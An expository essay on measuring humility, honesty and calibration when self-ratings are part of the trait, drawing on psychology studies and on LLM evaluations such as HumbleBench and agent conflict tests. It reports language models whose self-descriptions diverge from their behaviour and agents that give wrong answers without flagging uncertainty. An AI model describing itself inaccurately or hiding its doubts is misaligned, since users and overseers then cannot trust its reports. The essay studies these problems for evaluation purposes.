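# Measuring humility, honesty and calibration when the self-rating is part of the trait

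## Traits that include accurate self-report

Psychologists measure most personality traits with questionnaires. Respondents rate how well short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", describe them on a scale of perhaps one to five, and the psychologist averages the ratings into a score. AI researchers now give the same kind of questionnaire to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method relies on self-report, which is anything a person or model says about its own traits, behaviour, knowledge or states, as evidence of something separate from the report. It works badly for humility, honesty and calibration (the agreement between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right) because each of these traits includes describing oneself accurately. A person or model that lacks one of them can therefore score well because of that lack.

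A humble person may agree strongly with the statement "I am very humble" because it is true and they know it. An arrogant person may give the same answer because they think highly of themselves in every respect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Humility and Its Positive Effects* describes the arrogant respondent as essentially bragging. Kruse, Chancellor and Lyubomirsky (2017), in *State humility*, note that humble people may also score low, because they may not know they are humble or may not care to say so. Robinson's *I am so humble!* traces the puzzle back to Thomas Aquinas.

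In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) describe a "humility paradox" in which arrogant people sincerely believe that they are open to correction, while humble people rate themselves lower because they are more alert to their own mistakes. Intellectual humility here means recognizing that one's knowledge has limits and that one may be wrong. Rudnev and colleagues point out that to answer a general question about it without bias, a respondent would have to recall every occasion of meeting contrary evidence, judge how humbly they behaved each time, and combine the judgments into one number. A person who seldom notices being wrong will recall few such occasions and will probably judge their own behavior generously. Rudnev and colleagues infer that the top scorers on a humility questionnaire may be the least humble people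 in the sample. They argue partly by analogy with research in which the least competent people are often the most confident, so their argument shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Extraversion does not depend on accurate self-report. A woman who talks to people all day and thinks of herself as quiet is still an extravert, and someone else can detect her mistake. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 79 students to rate how much they did each of 20 everyday activities compared with the average person. The students then wore a small audio recorder for four days, and coders used the recordings to work out how often each student did each activity. Ratings and recorded behaviour correlated at .26 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was .55 for watching television but −.06 for talking one-on-one, so the ratings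 did not indicate which students talked one-on-one more.

### What each trait compares

Calibration compares confidence with correctness. If a forecaster gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence each and 80 of them are right, she is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This calculation does not use her rating of her own calibration, which is an advantage because that rating is also a judgment, and an overconfident person may well be overconfident about it too.

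Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes, and only indirectly on the facts. Suppose a manager tells a new colleague that she always answers messages within a day, and believes it, but her mailbox shows that she misses a third of them. Her self-description is inaccurate but not dishonest, because she said what she thought. If she had remembered the unanswered messages and said it anyway, it would have been both. A true statement can also be dishonest, as when someone who thinks himself unreliable claims to be reliable and happens to be right. A gap between someone's self-description and their behaviour is therefore not enough to show that they lied. An evaluator also needs some evidence of what the speaker believed at the time. A questionnaire is a poor source of that evidence, because anyone willing to deceive can do so when answering "I rarely lie".

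Humility depends on how a person's self-view compares with their actual standing and, on most accounts, on their attitude as well. The Association for Psychological Science article defines it as an accurate view of oneself together with an orientation towards other people, and Kruse and colleagues add that humble people lack a sense of superiority and entitlement. A surgeon who believes she is the best in her hospital may be right, but that doesn't show whether she feels entitled to special treatment. The psychologist Mark Leary reports that people who scored higher in humility did not play down their accomplishments, but were less inclined to think that others should treat them specially because of them. The humility scores in that research came from questionnaires, so it is weaker evidence about humble people than about people who describe themselves in humble terms. Still, it is a reason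 not to score self-deprecation as humility, since a capable person who talks herself down is wrong about her standing, just as a boaster is.

### Criteria, and two ways to miss them

All three comparisons check the self-report against a criterion, which is psychologists' term for a measure obtained independently of the report. The audio recorder supplied one. Vazire and Mehl set two requirements for a criterion, which had long conflicted in their field. It should be independent, because if researchers check people's self-ratings against the same people's accounts of their day, whatever distorts the ratings can also distort the accounts, making the ratings look more accurate than they are. It should also represent how someone ordinarily behaves, which an hour in a laboratory may not. Independence matters even more for humility than for talkativeness, because an arrogant person's second self-report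 is distorted by the same arrogance as the first.

Without a criterion, it is easy to mistake reliability for validity. A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when repeated, or if its items agree with one another. It has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. An arrogant man who calls himself humble every time he is asked gives a reliable answer but not a valid one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the same distinction for tests of ability: people who rely on an AI system care whether it can do mathematics, and its score on a particular set of problems is useful only as a sign of that.

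Self-reports can differ from their criterion in two separate ways. Bias is how far they are above or below it on average. Tracking is how well differences in the reports follow differences in the criterion, usually given as a correlation. Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships*, illustrate the difference with one partner's ratings of the other on four traits. The same arithmetic applies to four people rating themselves on a single trait. The two rows with a bias of +1 use their numbers.

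| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Bias | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Reports all one point too high | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Reports right on average, unrelated to the criterion | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports too high and partly reversed | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | +1 | −.71 |

Which kind of error matters depends on how the self-reports are used. If four applicants each rate themselves one point too high, an employer can still rank them correctly, but the extra point matters when the question is whether they overrate themselves. Self-reports that are right on average but wrong individually are especially easy to miss, because a study that published only means wouldn't reveal the errors.

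For the same reason, we need both the average difference and the correlation to interpret real data. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples and 33,033 people, compared self-ratings with informant reports (ratings by someone else) on the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The average difference was near zero (−.038), and self-ratings differed moderately only from strangers' ratings. That average could equally mean that people see themselves as their friends do or that their errors cancel out. A correlation can distinguish the two. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* found correlations of .63 to .72 for four of the five traits and .42 for openness, so the explanation that errors cancel out seems wrong, at least for these traits.

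It would be rash to carry that comfort over to humility, where the size of the error may depend on the trait. Let T be a person's true humility on a ten-point scale with 5 as its middle. Suppose that people below the middle overclaim and people above it underclaim, each by a fixed multiple b of their distance from the middle. The report R is then

R = T + b(5 − T).

With b at 0.5, an arrogant person at 2 reports 3.5 and a humble one at 8 reports 6.5, so their scores are closer together but still in the right order. With b at 1, both report 5. With b at 1.5, the arrogant person reports 6.5 and the humble one 3.5, which is the full humility paradox. The pair's average bias is zero in all three cases. An evaluator can't correct these reports by subtracting a constant, and can't work out b from the reports alone.

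Kruse and colleagues think the difficulty affects only items that name the trait openly, such as "I am a humble person", and that a questionnaire can avoid it by asking about the views and feelings a humble person would have. Such items may lower b, but testing whether they do still requires a criterion.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Researchers give a language model a questionnaire by turning each item into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the item prompt consists of an instruction, the statement, a numbered list of response options and a request to reply with a single number. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can score it without having it write an answer. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) ranked the probabilities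 of the response options and took the ranking as the model's choice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) sampled written answers instead. It gave each model each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation so that one answer could not influence the next, and used the mean as the model's score. For the seven models that expose their probabilities, the two scoring methods agreed almost perfectly.

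Scores obtained this way are consistent. The five scales that Contreras built from the answers had internal consistencies of .93 or higher, where 1 is the maximum. But they correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of how the same models behaved. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for Big Five questionnaires, where the answers were reliable but correlated with behaviour at only about .06 or .07.

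Language models may describe themselves inaccurately because of how they are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, much of it by people describing themselves. From this the model can learn which self-descriptions tend to go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* uses this skill in a prompt that lists a person's answers to a questionnaire and instructs the model to answer further items as that person would. Developers then train the model on responses they approve of, in which an assistant describes itself as helpful, careful and ready to admit mistakes. Neither stage has to involve comparing the model's self-description with its conduct, so a model could learn to say that it admits mistakes because that response is approved, whether or not it actually admits them.

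Contreras offers a version of this account as one possible mechanism but did not test it. Contreras also raises a rival explanation, that survey prompts bring out a manner of answering that ordinary conversation does not. The wording of the items probably contributes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that established items contain verbal cues that let a model recognise the trait and give the socially desirable answer, while realistic user requests contain far fewer.

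A model may still draw on something inside itself when it picks a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for this in eight fairly small models, using probes, which are formulas that estimate a state such as happy or sad from the activity inside the network. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. When they shifted the internal activity towards "happy", the ratings generally rose, so the ratings depended at least partly on that activity. But the ratings matched the probed state only weakly when it was measured before the question, and much better when it was measured afterwards, once the question itself had changed it. The ratings also changed little when the question was about how happy the user seemed. That last result weakens the case for reading the ratings as self-reports, although it comes from passing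 emotional states in small models and may not carry over to lasting traits or larger systems.

### The order of work

An evaluator of any of these traits should first specify whether it relates confidence to correctness, statements to beliefs, or self-view to standing and attitude, because evidence about one relation may reveal very little about the others. The evaluator should then find a criterion that fits the relation and does not depend on the respondent's own opinion. Checking for faking has to come before scoring, because a respondent who hides the truth has a different fault from one who is sincerely mistaken, yet both can get the same score. Scoring should separate bias from tracking, and it needs care because some popular ways of computing self-rating errors create part of the error they measure. With a language model, the evaluator must also test whether the self-report is specific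 to that model or would describe AI systems in general equally well. If developers then train the model, the evaluator needs to measure both the self-report and the behaviour again, because training can improve a model's self-report without changing its behaviour.

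## Measuring humility with outside raters and behaviour

A criterion for humility has to fit a definition of humility, and psychologists have not agreed on one. In *Embarrassment of riches in the measurement of humility*, McElroy-Heltzel, Davis and colleagues reviewed 22 measures, compared what their items cover, and recommended a consolidated definition. The disagreement matters especially for self-ratings, because how we would expect an ideally humble person to answer depends on the definition.

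### What an ideally humble person would answer

The philosopher Julia Driver holds that a modest person underestimates her own worth. Her account is of modesty, and *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes* (Hughes, 2022) notes that she allows a humble person to describe himself accurately. But if humility worked the way she thinks modesty does, an ideally humble violinist would rate her playing below its real standard. If she regarded humility as a merit, she would underrate her humility too, and would get a low score on the questionnaire item "I am humble" because she has the trait.

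Other philosophers think humility requires accurate self-assessment. Robinson includes Aquinas, who thought that humble people correctly see themselves as lowly, and Nancy Snow, for whom humility means appraising one's limitations accurately and letting them influence one's behaviour. On this account, an ideally humble person rates herself accurately on every trait, including humility, so she answers "very humble". Self-ratings are misleading on this account only because less humble people also give that answer.

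A third account, by Dennis Whitcomb and colleagues, has influenced psychologists most. They define intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Someone who does this will readily agree that she may be wrong. But if an item asks how reliably she considers opposing evidence, she will remember the times she didn't, so Westbrook (2022), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, expects her to choose a moderate score. He also mentions the objection that a person could meet this definition and still be arrogant.

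Robinson prefers to define humility as inattention to one's own status and merits. He traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who argued in 1874 that humility should restrain self-admiration without changing our opinions of ourselves, which should be true. Someone who is humble in this sense has hardly considered how humble she is. She may pick the middle of the scale or guess quickly from whatever she remembers, so her error is more likely to be random than downward. A top score on "I am humble" is therefore clearly the ideal respondent's answer only on the accuracy account.

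Some philosophers think that saying "I am humble" defeats itself, however humility is defined. Robinson calls this the self-attribution paradox, in which people who say they are humble typically are not, and humble people typically don't say so, because saying it is usually an attempt to impress. Hughes replies that "I am humble" is odd to say but not contradictory. Saying "there are no sentences" produces a counterexample, but a humble person can have an ordinary reason to say "I am humble". In his example, a student looking for a humble dissertation advisor asks a professor whether he is humble, and he says yes. She has already seen him play down his achievements and heard good reports from his colleagues, so it would be strange for her to hold the answer against him.

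A questionnaire is more like Laura's question than like a boast, since the respondent did not raise the subject. The paradox is therefore a poor reason to reject self-ratings. But the example gives them little support, because Laura's confidence comes from watching Smith and listening to his colleagues, and a vain professor would also have said yes. Robinson describes another paradox that threatens questionnaires more directly. Martin Luther wrote that true humility never knows that it is humble, and if he was right, humble people cannot report their humility even in private. Hughes rejects this paradox too. An evaluator needs to know how far humble people in fact rate themselves too low and arrogant people too high, but does not have to settle whether Luther was right.

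### When the scale reverses

The formula R = T + b(5 − T) assumed that these two errors are equally strong. The next model is also only an illustration with invented values, but it gives each error its own strength. Let h be a person's true humility, from 0 to 1, and r the humility they report:

r = h + b(1 − h) − mh

Boasting, b(1 − h), adds most to the reports of the least humble people, while understatement, mh, takes most from the reports of the humblest. Collecting the terms in h gives r = b + (1 − b − m)h, so each extra unit of true humility changes the report by 1 − b − m.

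| b (boasting) | m (understatement) | Slope | Report at h = 0.9 | Report at h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The scale reverses when b and m add up to more than 1, which can happen without either being extreme. If m is 0.5 but nobody boasts, the humbler person still gets the higher score.

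A scale can become nearly useless well before it reverses and humbler people start to score lower. Suppose that true humility has a standard deviation of 0.2 and that each report also contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If people report without distortion, reports and true humility correlate at .89. If reports rise by only 0.2 points for each point of true humility, the correlation falls to .37, because the differences in reports due to true humility shrink to a fifth while the random error stays the same size. We would therefore expect a badly distorted scale that has not reversed to show a weak positive correlation with a good criterion.

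The model gives everyone the same b and m, which is probably wrong. Westbrook argues that questionnaires on intellectual humility mostly measure whether people value being reasonable. A person who despises open-mindedness will say so and correctly get a low score. But he thinks that among people who prize it, humbler people may score lower, as in the humility paradox. Scores could then rise with humility in the general population and fall with it in a university department.

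### Indirect scores and the reports of friends

Some researchers have tried to measure humility by subtracting other people's ratings of a person from the person's self-rating. Chancellor and Lyubomirsky (2013), in *Humble Beginnings*, object that this requires humble people, who supposedly think little about themselves, to rate themselves with numerical precision. The ideal score also depends on whether humility means accuracy, which would make it zero, or underestimation, which would make it negative. Difference scores also have statistical faults, partly because the self-rating is a component of the score.

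The choice of raters matters too. In *Development and initial validation of an implicit measure of humility*, Rowatt, Powers and colleagues (2006) telephoned friends, partners and relatives whom 53 students had named. On a scale from 0 (very arrogant) to 100 (very humble), the students rated themselves 66 on average, and their acquaintances rated them 79. The gap could mean that the typical student underestimates their own humility, but it is at least as likely that people speak generously about their friends, especially on the telephone. Rowatt and colleagues allow for this possibility.

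Their own solution was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In the first block of trials, participants press one key for words about themselves ("me", "mine") and for humble words ("modest", "respectful"), and another key for words about others and for arrogant words. In the second block, the humble and arrogant words swap keys. Someone who associates themselves with humility should be faster in the first block. The students averaged 832 milliseconds a word in the first block and 945 in the second.

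People find this test hard to fake, and its trials agreed well with one another (an internal consistency of .87). But scores two weeks apart correlated at only .45, and scores barely correlated with acquaintances' ratings (−.03 to .18, depending on the rating scale). Among the 23 students with three raters each, the three correlations were .48, .22 and .07, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. A more basic weakness is that the speed of an association depends on how a person thinks of himself, so an arrogant man who sincerely believes he is modest should pair "me" with "modest" quickly. The test has no obvious way to detect this kind of mistake, though it may detect people who lie about their humility.

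Don Davis and colleagues therefore proposed having other people judge a person's humility, and called what they measured relational humility. *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance* (Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt, 2015) describes it as a social judgment about a person, not an attribute inside them. The hope is that other people's ratings escape self-enhancement, the tendency to see or present oneself more favourably than the criterion warrants. Chancellor and Lyubomirsky add that this works only if humility produces behaviour that the raters can see and use.

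Agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings varies widely. Meagher and colleagues cite work on Honesty-Humility, a broader dimension that combines modesty with sincerity and fairness, in which the correlation was .22 for casual acquaintances and .60 for romantic partners. Partners have seen more of the person, but they have also spent years hearing the person's own account. In the telephone study, the correlations were .36 and .43 on the two longer humility scales. If friends judge even roughly correctly, those figures count against a general reversal. Davis and colleagues came closest to finding one, with a correlation of −.31 between self-ratings and others' ratings of humility among people who had spent about three hours together. Truly humble people may have rated themselves lower, as Meagher and colleagues suggest, but three hours is also a short time for others to identify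 who is humble.

Informants' feelings about the people they rate may affect their ratings. In *Intellectual Humility*, McElroy, Rice and colleagues developed a scale for rating someone else's intellectual humility and used it in a 105-person study of a religious leader's major betrayal. Raters who saw the leader as more humble also reported more trust and forgiveness. This correlation could arise because humility helps to repair relationships or because people who have forgiven someone describe them more kindly.

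### What a group can agree on

Averaging several raters removes some of these private feelings, if the raters agree. Meagher and colleagues tested this with groups of three to five students who did not know each other. Each student told the group one strength and one weakness. The groups then brainstormed about how the world would change if everyone grew two extra thumbs. Next, they spent five minutes on three examination problems, and the experimenter went through their mistakes. Finally, each student rated everyone in the group, including themselves, on items such as "Can learn from others" and "Believes own ideas superior to other's ideas".

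The analysis splits the variation in ratings into how a rater rates people in general, how people in general rate the target, and a remainder that is specific to the pair or is error. Only the second part reflects consensus among raters. Among the 120 students in the analysis, it made up 2.5 per cent of the variation in ratings of intellectual humility and none of the variation in ratings of arrogance, compared with 27 per cent for extraversion. Raters' general tendencies made up 32 per cent of the variation in humility ratings. After twenty minutes, strangers agreed on who was outgoing but not on who was humble, even though the tasks were meant to bring humility out.

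The second study used 103 students in 23 teams that had worked together in class for a semester. Consensus was now 10.5 per cent for humility and 26 per cent for arrogance. After correction for unreliable measurement, self-ratings correlated with the team's view at .21 for humility, which was not significantly different from zero, and at .39 for arrogance.

Meagher and colleagues then looked for self-enhancement among students who scored high on humility. Students self-enhanced if they rated themselves higher on other qualities than predicted by their team's opinion of them and their own way of rating everyone. The table gives the correlation between this excess and each measure of humility.

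| Excess self-rating on | Self-rated humility | Team-rated humility |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | .42 | .02 |
| Leadership | .38 | .07 |
| Openness | .31 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .29 | .12 |
| Self-esteem | .25 | .19 |
| Being funny | .22 | −.07 |

All six correlations for self-rated humility were statistically significant, and none of those for team-rated humility were. The simpler explanation is that students who overrate themselves in general also overrate their humility. Humble people may instead be more competent than their teammates notice, but Meagher and colleagues doubt that they are also funnier.

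These results are good evidence against the self-ratings but weaker evidence for the team ratings. In the first column, the same student supplies both numbers, so a habit of self-flattery raises both. The numbers in the second column come from different people, so they don't share that bias. Team ratings of any trait, such as punctuality, would have the same advantage.

The teams may also have been rating something other than humility. Their ratings of humility correlated at −.98 with their ratings of arrogance and at .98 with their ratings of agreeableness, again after correction. A quiet, pleasant student who privately looked down on the others would presumably have scored well. Team-rated humility also went with better marks when teammates awarded them (.38, just short of significance) but not with marks for individual work (.02), so popularity could explain that result too. Students who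 called themselves intellectually arrogant got better individual marks (.37). Some of them may have been right that their ideas were superior, in which case any fault was in their attitude rather than their self-assessment.

### Whether the questionnaires predict behaviour

Self-ratings could differ from teammates' ratings and still predict what people do. The General Intellectual Humility Scale, by Mark Leary and colleagues, has six items, including one on whether people accept that their beliefs could be wrong. The items concern how people treat evidence, so it is fair to test whether scores predict how people handle it. Westbrook gave the scale to 481 American adults whom he had selected to match the country's spread of political opinion. He chose outcomes that should depend on having intellectual humility and not just on admiring it.

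The first was belief in poorly supported claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. People with higher humility scores believed such claims slightly less on average (−.13), but they did not reliably endorse fewer of them or feel certain about fewer. The most relevant count was of claims that people believed and also said they had carefully researched, and its correlation with humility scores was .01.

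Westbrook also measured the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think oneself less prone than others to biases that affect nearly everyone. Participants read about seven such biases and rated how likely they and the average person were to show each one. People with higher humility scores had a larger blind spot (.17), even when Westbrook controlled for scientific reasoning, whereas people who are aware of their own limitations should have a smaller one. The scale did better on global warming, where higher scorers were more likely to accept that humans are causing it, even allowing for their politics. But political views divided high scorers just as much as low scorers, although Westbrook had expected humility to narrow the gap.

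These correlations are small. A correlation of .17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in blind spots, which is too weak to show that higher scores indicate less humility. But the correlations do suggest that a high score partly reflects a favourable opinion of one's own mind.

Westbrook's review also contains the best evidence on the other side. Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann found that people who scored higher on their nine-item scale preferred reading about an opposing view to reading about one they agreed with. Leary and colleagues gave people strong or weak arguments for flossing. Among people who did not floss regularly, those with higher humility scores were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Regular flossers showed no such effect, and Westbrook suggests that people may look harder at arguments that challenge their habits, regardless of humility. That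 could explain a difference between flossers and non-flossers, but not why non-flossers with higher humility scores did better than those with lower scores.

The scales can predict at least some relevant behaviour in the right direction, which a fully reversed scale would not. But Westbrook would expect most of that behaviour from anyone who tries to be reasonable. A harder test would use situations in which people have something to lose by being humble. Chancellor and Lyubomirsky call these stress tests, and their examples include receiving praise, sharing credit, discussing one's failures and dealing with someone of lower status. The researchers writing for the Association for Psychological Science recommend combining measures of such behaviour with self-ratings and other people's ratings. Language models have no old friends who could rate them, but an evaluator can test them in thousands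 of situations.

### Rejecting every option

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with 27 image-processing models. Their test, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about photographs, each with four specific answers and "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier language model, drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them all by hand and discarded 45 per cent. "None of the above" is correct for about one question in seven. In one of these, the object on a table is a loaf of bread, and a model that answers that there is one sandwich is wrong.

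Gemini-3-Flash had the best overall accuracy, at 77 per cent, but it chose "None of the above" for only 52 per cent of the questions where that was correct. Tong and colleagues' "humility score" averages two rates: how often a model rejects all the options when none is correct, and how often it avoids doing so when one is correct. A model that rejected all the options every time would get 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, for a score of 50.

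This protects the score against complete refusal but not against a partial tendency to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(correct rejections) − z(false rejections)

Here "correct rejections" is the share of questions with no valid option for which the model chose "None of the above", and "false rejections" is the share of questions with a valid option for which it chose that answer. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Applying the formula to the published rates gives the last column below.

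| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct rejections (%) | False rejections (%) | Humility score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.8 | 52.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 | 1.72 |
| Cambrian | 55.6 | 65.3 | 28.6 | 68.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.2 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 64.6 | 1.39 |

Cambrian has a higher humility score than Qwen2.5-VL because it rejects everything far more often, but it is worse at telling which questions have no valid answer.

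Tong and colleagues found the same thing when they instructed 20 of the models to be cautious. The models rejected more often but were no better at distinguishing when they should. Correct rejections rose from 26 to 37 per cent and the average humility score rose by about three points, but false rejections doubled and average d′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02.

Five annotators scored 80 for humility on a sample of the questions, while the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 75 on the same ones. The annotators' lead could come entirely from a greater readiness to reject, because they also made more false rejections (7.6 against 3.3 per cent) and d′ is about 1.9 for both. The estimate is rough, since each annotator saw only eight of these questions for which "None of the above" was correct. Most of the open models were much further behind the annotators.

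HumbleBench therefore measures a mixture of visual accuracy and a tendency to reject. It may not measure humility as well, because "None of the above" doesn't mean "I don't know". A model that correctly identifies the loaf can reject "sandwich" with complete confidence and no awareness of its limitations. Tong and colleagues treat the behaviour as only one observable facet of humility. A variant that replaces the photograph with random noise comes closer to measuring humility, because the model has no visual evidence for any specific answer. The 20 open models still chose a specific answer for nearly half of these questions.

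### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied agents rather than single answers. Agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The researchers first found questions on which a model already held a firm belief. In one setting, they gave the agent two passages that contradicted each other or, as a control, two that agreed. In another, they used long research tasks on which the model's initial belief was confident and wrong, so that the agent might find contrary evidence as it worked.

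They scored three behaviours, using GPT-5 as a judge for the first and third. Identify measures whether the agent recognised a conflict before its final answer. Solve measures whether it then made a new tool call, never repeated an identical one, and finished properly. Escalate is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent told the user that uncertainty remained.

The contradictory passages greatly reduced accuracy. An agent running GPT-5 got 58 per cent of the control questions right but only 3 per cent of the conflict questions. On the research tasks, the agents often came across the decisive information early. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right one were most common in the first tenth of the steps. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 out of 100 for recognising conflicts (Identify) on one set of tasks, but its wrong answers often carried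 no warning. Across all combinations of agent and task set, the share of wrong answers that carried a warning fell from about 38 per cent where accuracy was low to under 10 per cent where it was high.

This does not show that more capable agents are less humble. The comparison covers only a few agents, all running models that newer ones have since overtaken, and they got different questions wrong. An accurate agent's remaining errors may be the ones where the evidence was most misleading, and a thoroughly misled agent has no uncertainty left to report. In the research tasks, Sun and colleagues also counted a conflict wherever the model had started with a wrong belief, even if no contrary evidence turned up during the run, so an agent could lose marks for missing a conflict it never encountered.

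The three scores also differ in how easily indiscriminate caution can raise them. An agent that reported conflicts everywhere would lose marks on Identify, because the control tasks would reveal its false alarms. Solve rewards effort regardless of the result. Escalate doesn't penalise false alarms, because it counts only wrong answers, so an agent that ended every reply with "this may be wrong" would get full marks.

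That makes the effect of prompting hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On one set of tasks, the share of wrong answers in which the agent running GPT-5 warned users rose from 2 to 61 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 30 to 23 per cent. The agent can evidently express doubt when told to. But the cautious prompt in HumbleBench also produced more correct rejections, and the false rejections in that test showed that discrimination had not improved.

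Escalate does not measure how often an agent warns users when it is right. Suppose two agents each get half their answers right and attach a warning to 60 per cent of their wrong answers. They would get the same score on Escalate even if the first also attached a warning to 60 per cent of its right answers and the second to only 10 per cent. The first agent's warnings would carry no information, because an answer with a warning would still be as likely to be right as wrong. An answer with a warning from the second agent would be wrong about 86 per cent of the time.

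## Measuring honesty against known odds and stated beliefs

Arrogant people may sincerely misjudge their own humility, but people who cheat usually know it and can deny it on a questionnaire. Schild, Moshagen and colleagues (2020), in *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor*, give "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large" as a sample item from a widely used scale. We would expect agreement from people who never take bribes, but also from people who take them and lie about it. If most dishonest people answered that way, the scores would not distinguish them from honest people, or dishonest people could even score higher, as arrogant people can on humility scales.

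The item comes from the ten-item scale for Honesty-Humility, one of the six dimensions of the HEXACO model of personality. Researchers need an independent measure of cheating to find out whether dishonest people's lies ruin the scale.

### Cheating tasks with known odds

The usual solution is a game of chance whose outcome only the participant sees. In the coin-toss task, a participant tosses a coin in private and reports the result, knowing that heads earns a payment and tails earns nothing. In the dice version, the participant rolls a die and says whether it showed a particular number. Someone who lost can claim the money with no risk of being caught, because some participants really do win.

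The experimenter never learns what any coin showed but does know the odds. Let p be the chance of winning honestly, and d the share of people willing to lie, meaning that they claim the win whatever happens. Everyone else claims it only after winning. The share of participants who say yes is then

P(yes) = d + (1 − d)p

and solving for d gives

d = (P(yes) − p) / (1 − p).

*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) includes a study by Müller and Moshagen in which 460 people had a one-in-four chance of winning €5. If everyone had been honest, about 25 per cent would have reported winning, but 35.9 per cent did. The estimated proportion of dishonest people, d, is therefore (0.359 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.145.

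About 165 of the 460 participants said yes. The formula implies that 67 participants were willing to lie. About 17 of those 67 would have won anyway, which leaves 50 who lied. The other 98 yes answers came from honest winners. Fewer than a third of the people who said yes had lied, and the data don't show which ones. The method can show that a particular person didn't lie only if that person said no, and so turned down money they could have claimed.

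The group estimate is uncertain too. With 460 participants, sampling error alone gives the estimate of 14.5 per cent a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 20 per cent. Dividing by 1 − p magnifies this error most when p is high, so a task that most people win honestly needs many more participants. But if p is very low, a claim to have won looks like a lie, and even a dishonest person may hesitate to make it.

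Schild and colleagues tested whether the odds matter by asking people to toss a coin 15 times. The number of heads needed to earn a bonus varied by condition from 5 to 12, so the chance of winning honestly ranged from 94 per cent to under 2 per cent. In the first study, the estimates of d ranged from 29 to 64 per cent, but the differences were not significant. Across three studies with 5,297 participants, people cheated more when the honest odds were better. Heck and colleagues had found no clear effect of the odds, but they tested a narrower range. An estimate of d therefore describes a group of people in a particular task, not the share of liars in the population.

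The formula also counts several kinds of conduct as willingness to lie. Some participants never toss the coin, and others keep tossing until they win.

To identify individual liars, Perugini and Leone filmed the die rolls and excluded everyone who had really won. Any of the remaining 37 people who claimed a win was therefore lying, and about six did. But filming means that the privacy that makes people feel free to cheat is no longer real.

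### Whether honesty scores predict cheating

Heck and colleagues combined the raw data from 16 studies in which people had completed the Honesty-Humility scale and had one chance, or in a few cases two, to cheat for money, giving 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. The overall estimate of d was 26 per cent, with a plausible range of 19 to 34, but d varied a great deal between studies. Applying the formula to the published rates gives about 2 per cent in one sample and 48 per cent in another, where the payment was only 25 cents.

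Honest people who get lucky also say yes, so an ordinary regression that treats every yes as a sign of dishonesty would understate any link with personality. Heck and colleagues therefore built the formula into their analysis. Their model uses each person's questionnaire score to predict the probability that they are willing to lie, then uses the odds of the task to convert that into a probability of saying yes.

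The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.53 (range 0.47 to 0.60), so the odds of being willing to lie fall by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score. The estimated probability of being willing to lie was 38 per cent for people one standard deviation below the average and 15 per cent for people one standard deviation above it. In a task with a one-in-four chance of winning, about 54 per cent of the lower-scoring group and 36 per cent of the higher-scoring group would report a win.

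If dishonest people had hidden their dishonesty on the questionnaire, the odds ratio would have been close to 1. If they had claimed more honesty than honest people did, it would have been above 1. The self-ratings therefore carried some information about honesty, at least under these conditions. But the scores are a poor guide to whether a particular person will lie. Even among people scoring one standard deviation below the average for honesty, most were probably unwilling to lie, and the estimated probability of being willing to lie was under 50 per cent for 92 per cent of participants.

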